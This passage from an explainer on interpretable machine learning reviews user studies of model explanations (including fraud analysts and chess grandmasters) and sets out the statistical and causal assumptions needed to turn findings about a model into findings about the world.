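*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect unknown faults, and proposes a way to measure how well any kind of explanation does this. But even if an explanation contains evidence of a fault, a person still has to notice it.

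### Professionals and their confidence

A domain expert might notice more than these participants did. Few of the experiments can show this, because most of them recruited either lay people or people who know machine learning. An exception is a trial by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, which included professional fraud analysts:

| Study | Participants | Task |
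|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 lay people | Estimate apartment prices |
| Kim and colleagues | 950 people, mostly with little knowledge of machine learning | Judge image labels |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 320 lay people and 11 machine-learning researchers | Judge image labels |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model | Decide whether to recommend a classifier |
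| Kaur and colleagues | 11 data scientists observed, 197 people surveyed | Examine an income model |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | 37 people, including 5 professional fraud analysts | Judge whether a case is risky |

The 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on card fraud, loans, income and maternal health. They saw the model's risk score and usually a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what replaces a feature when the calculation leaves it out. One version uses zero, for example, and another uses values from similar cases.

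No version made people's decisions significantly more accurate than the score alone, but three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50 to 60%. The version also affected how clear people found the explanations. The odds of calling a chart clear were 52% above average when the replacement values came from each feature separately, and 43% below average when they were zero.

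Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, see a risk that explanations encourage people to rely too much on the model. Higher confidence does not prove this. It would be stronger evidence if people agreed more often with wrong scores, but overall accuracy can hide such a change if they also agreed more often with correct ones. With five analysts and only one fraud dataset out of five, the study cannot settle whether professionals benefit from explanations. In the earlier trial, in which ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses, explanations also increased confidence without significantly improving accuracy.

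The trial also tested whether automatic measures of explanation quality predict how people respond to the explanations. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that such explanations are easier to use. Nguyen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues likewise found that measures of how well a heatmap locates the object were poor predictors of how well people performed with it. Someone choosing a method for a hospital or a bank therefore has to test it with the people who will use it.

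### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

Experts can also learn new ideas from a model. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human, so it may use ideas that people haven't discovered. Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas in its activations and chose chess positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions illustrating the same ideas.

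The positions are prototypes because each one represents something inside the network. Experts seem to have learned from them, which a test of lay people looking at heatmaps of birds could hardly have shown. But four players is a very small sample, and a player can choose AlphaZero's move without understanding the reason for it.

Chess is also an unusually favourable subject. Its rules are completely known, and a player can test a new idea by playing it. A biologist who finds something new in a model can't assume that it also holds in nature.

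### From the model to the world

Roscher and colleagues distinguish an algorithmic explanation, which gives the causes of a model's decision, from a scientific one, which concerns the thing under study. Getting from the first to the second requires an argument. Freiesleben and colleagues average the predicted mathematics grades of pupils with the same Portuguese grade, and their example illustrates what this step requires.

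Let m(x) be the true average outcome for cases with features x. In the example, this is the average mathematics grade of all pupils who have the same recorded attributes. For any model f, the expected squared error on new cases splits into two parts:

error = (variation among cases with identical features) + (average of (f(x) − m(x))²)

No model can reduce the first part, so the best possible model is m itself. If f is close to m, averaging its predictions over pupils with a Portuguese grade of 12 gives roughly the true average mathematics grade of such pupils. A finding about the model has then become a finding about pupils, on several assumptions:

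- **The question concerns the data.** How two grades vary together is a fact about pupils. What a hidden unit does is a fact about one network, and an equally accurate network may have no such unit.
- **The model is close to m.** The network's squared error on unseen pupils was 8.9, so the second part can't be much more than 8.9, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 points on the 20-point scale. The gap could also be far smaller, and the error alone doesn't show how much of it is unavoidable variation.
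- **The loss suits the question.** Squared errors lead to averages, and absolute errors lead to medians. For the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the first would give 6 and the second 3.
- **The inputs are realistic.** A small test error says nothing about f on combinations of features that never occur.
- **The sample represents the population.** Data from Portuguese schools may not describe pupils elsewhere.
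- **The result is stable.** It should be larger than the differences that come from retraining the model or drawing another sample.

Of these methods, averages over real cases fit the assumptions best. Partial dependence can violate the fourth assumption when features are correlated. The weights of a linear model describe how to extract a signal, and finding where the signal is requires Haufe and colleagues' conversion. A prototype computed with a density can show what a typical member of a class looks like, but only if both the classifier and the density are accurate.

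Even if all these assumptions hold, the result is only an association. Suppose diligent pupils do well in both subjects, and extra lessons in Portuguese don't make anyone more diligent. The lessons could then raise Portuguese grades without affecting mathematics, even if a model had accurately predicted one grade from the other before they began. The pneumonia model had the same problem. It predicted a lower risk for asthma patients, which was true of the records but depended on the care those patients had received. A causal conclusion requires either an experiment or good reason to believe that the analysis accounts for every important common cause.

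### Confirming a discovery

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* describes a discovery that began with interpretation. Lissak and colleagues studied how a language model represents Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts. Psychologists can understand and test this idea without the model, which makes it more useful to them than a list of influential words.

Testing the model on more posts from the same people would be weak confirmation, because those posts would probably share any bias in the original data. A more convincing test would measure boredom with a questionnaire in a new group of people and check whether it predicts later suicidal thoughts, after allowing for known risks such as depression. To show that boredom causes these thoughts, researchers would need to reduce boredom in a randomly chosen group and compare that group with the rest.

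*Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a similar sequence of steps using a simulated study of 500 people and 144 species of microbes. Researchers can interpret the model to find the species and periods that distinguish healthy people from sick ones, then change those features directly in controlled experiments. Neuroscientists already follow up a model's predictions this way when they test computed images on real neurons.
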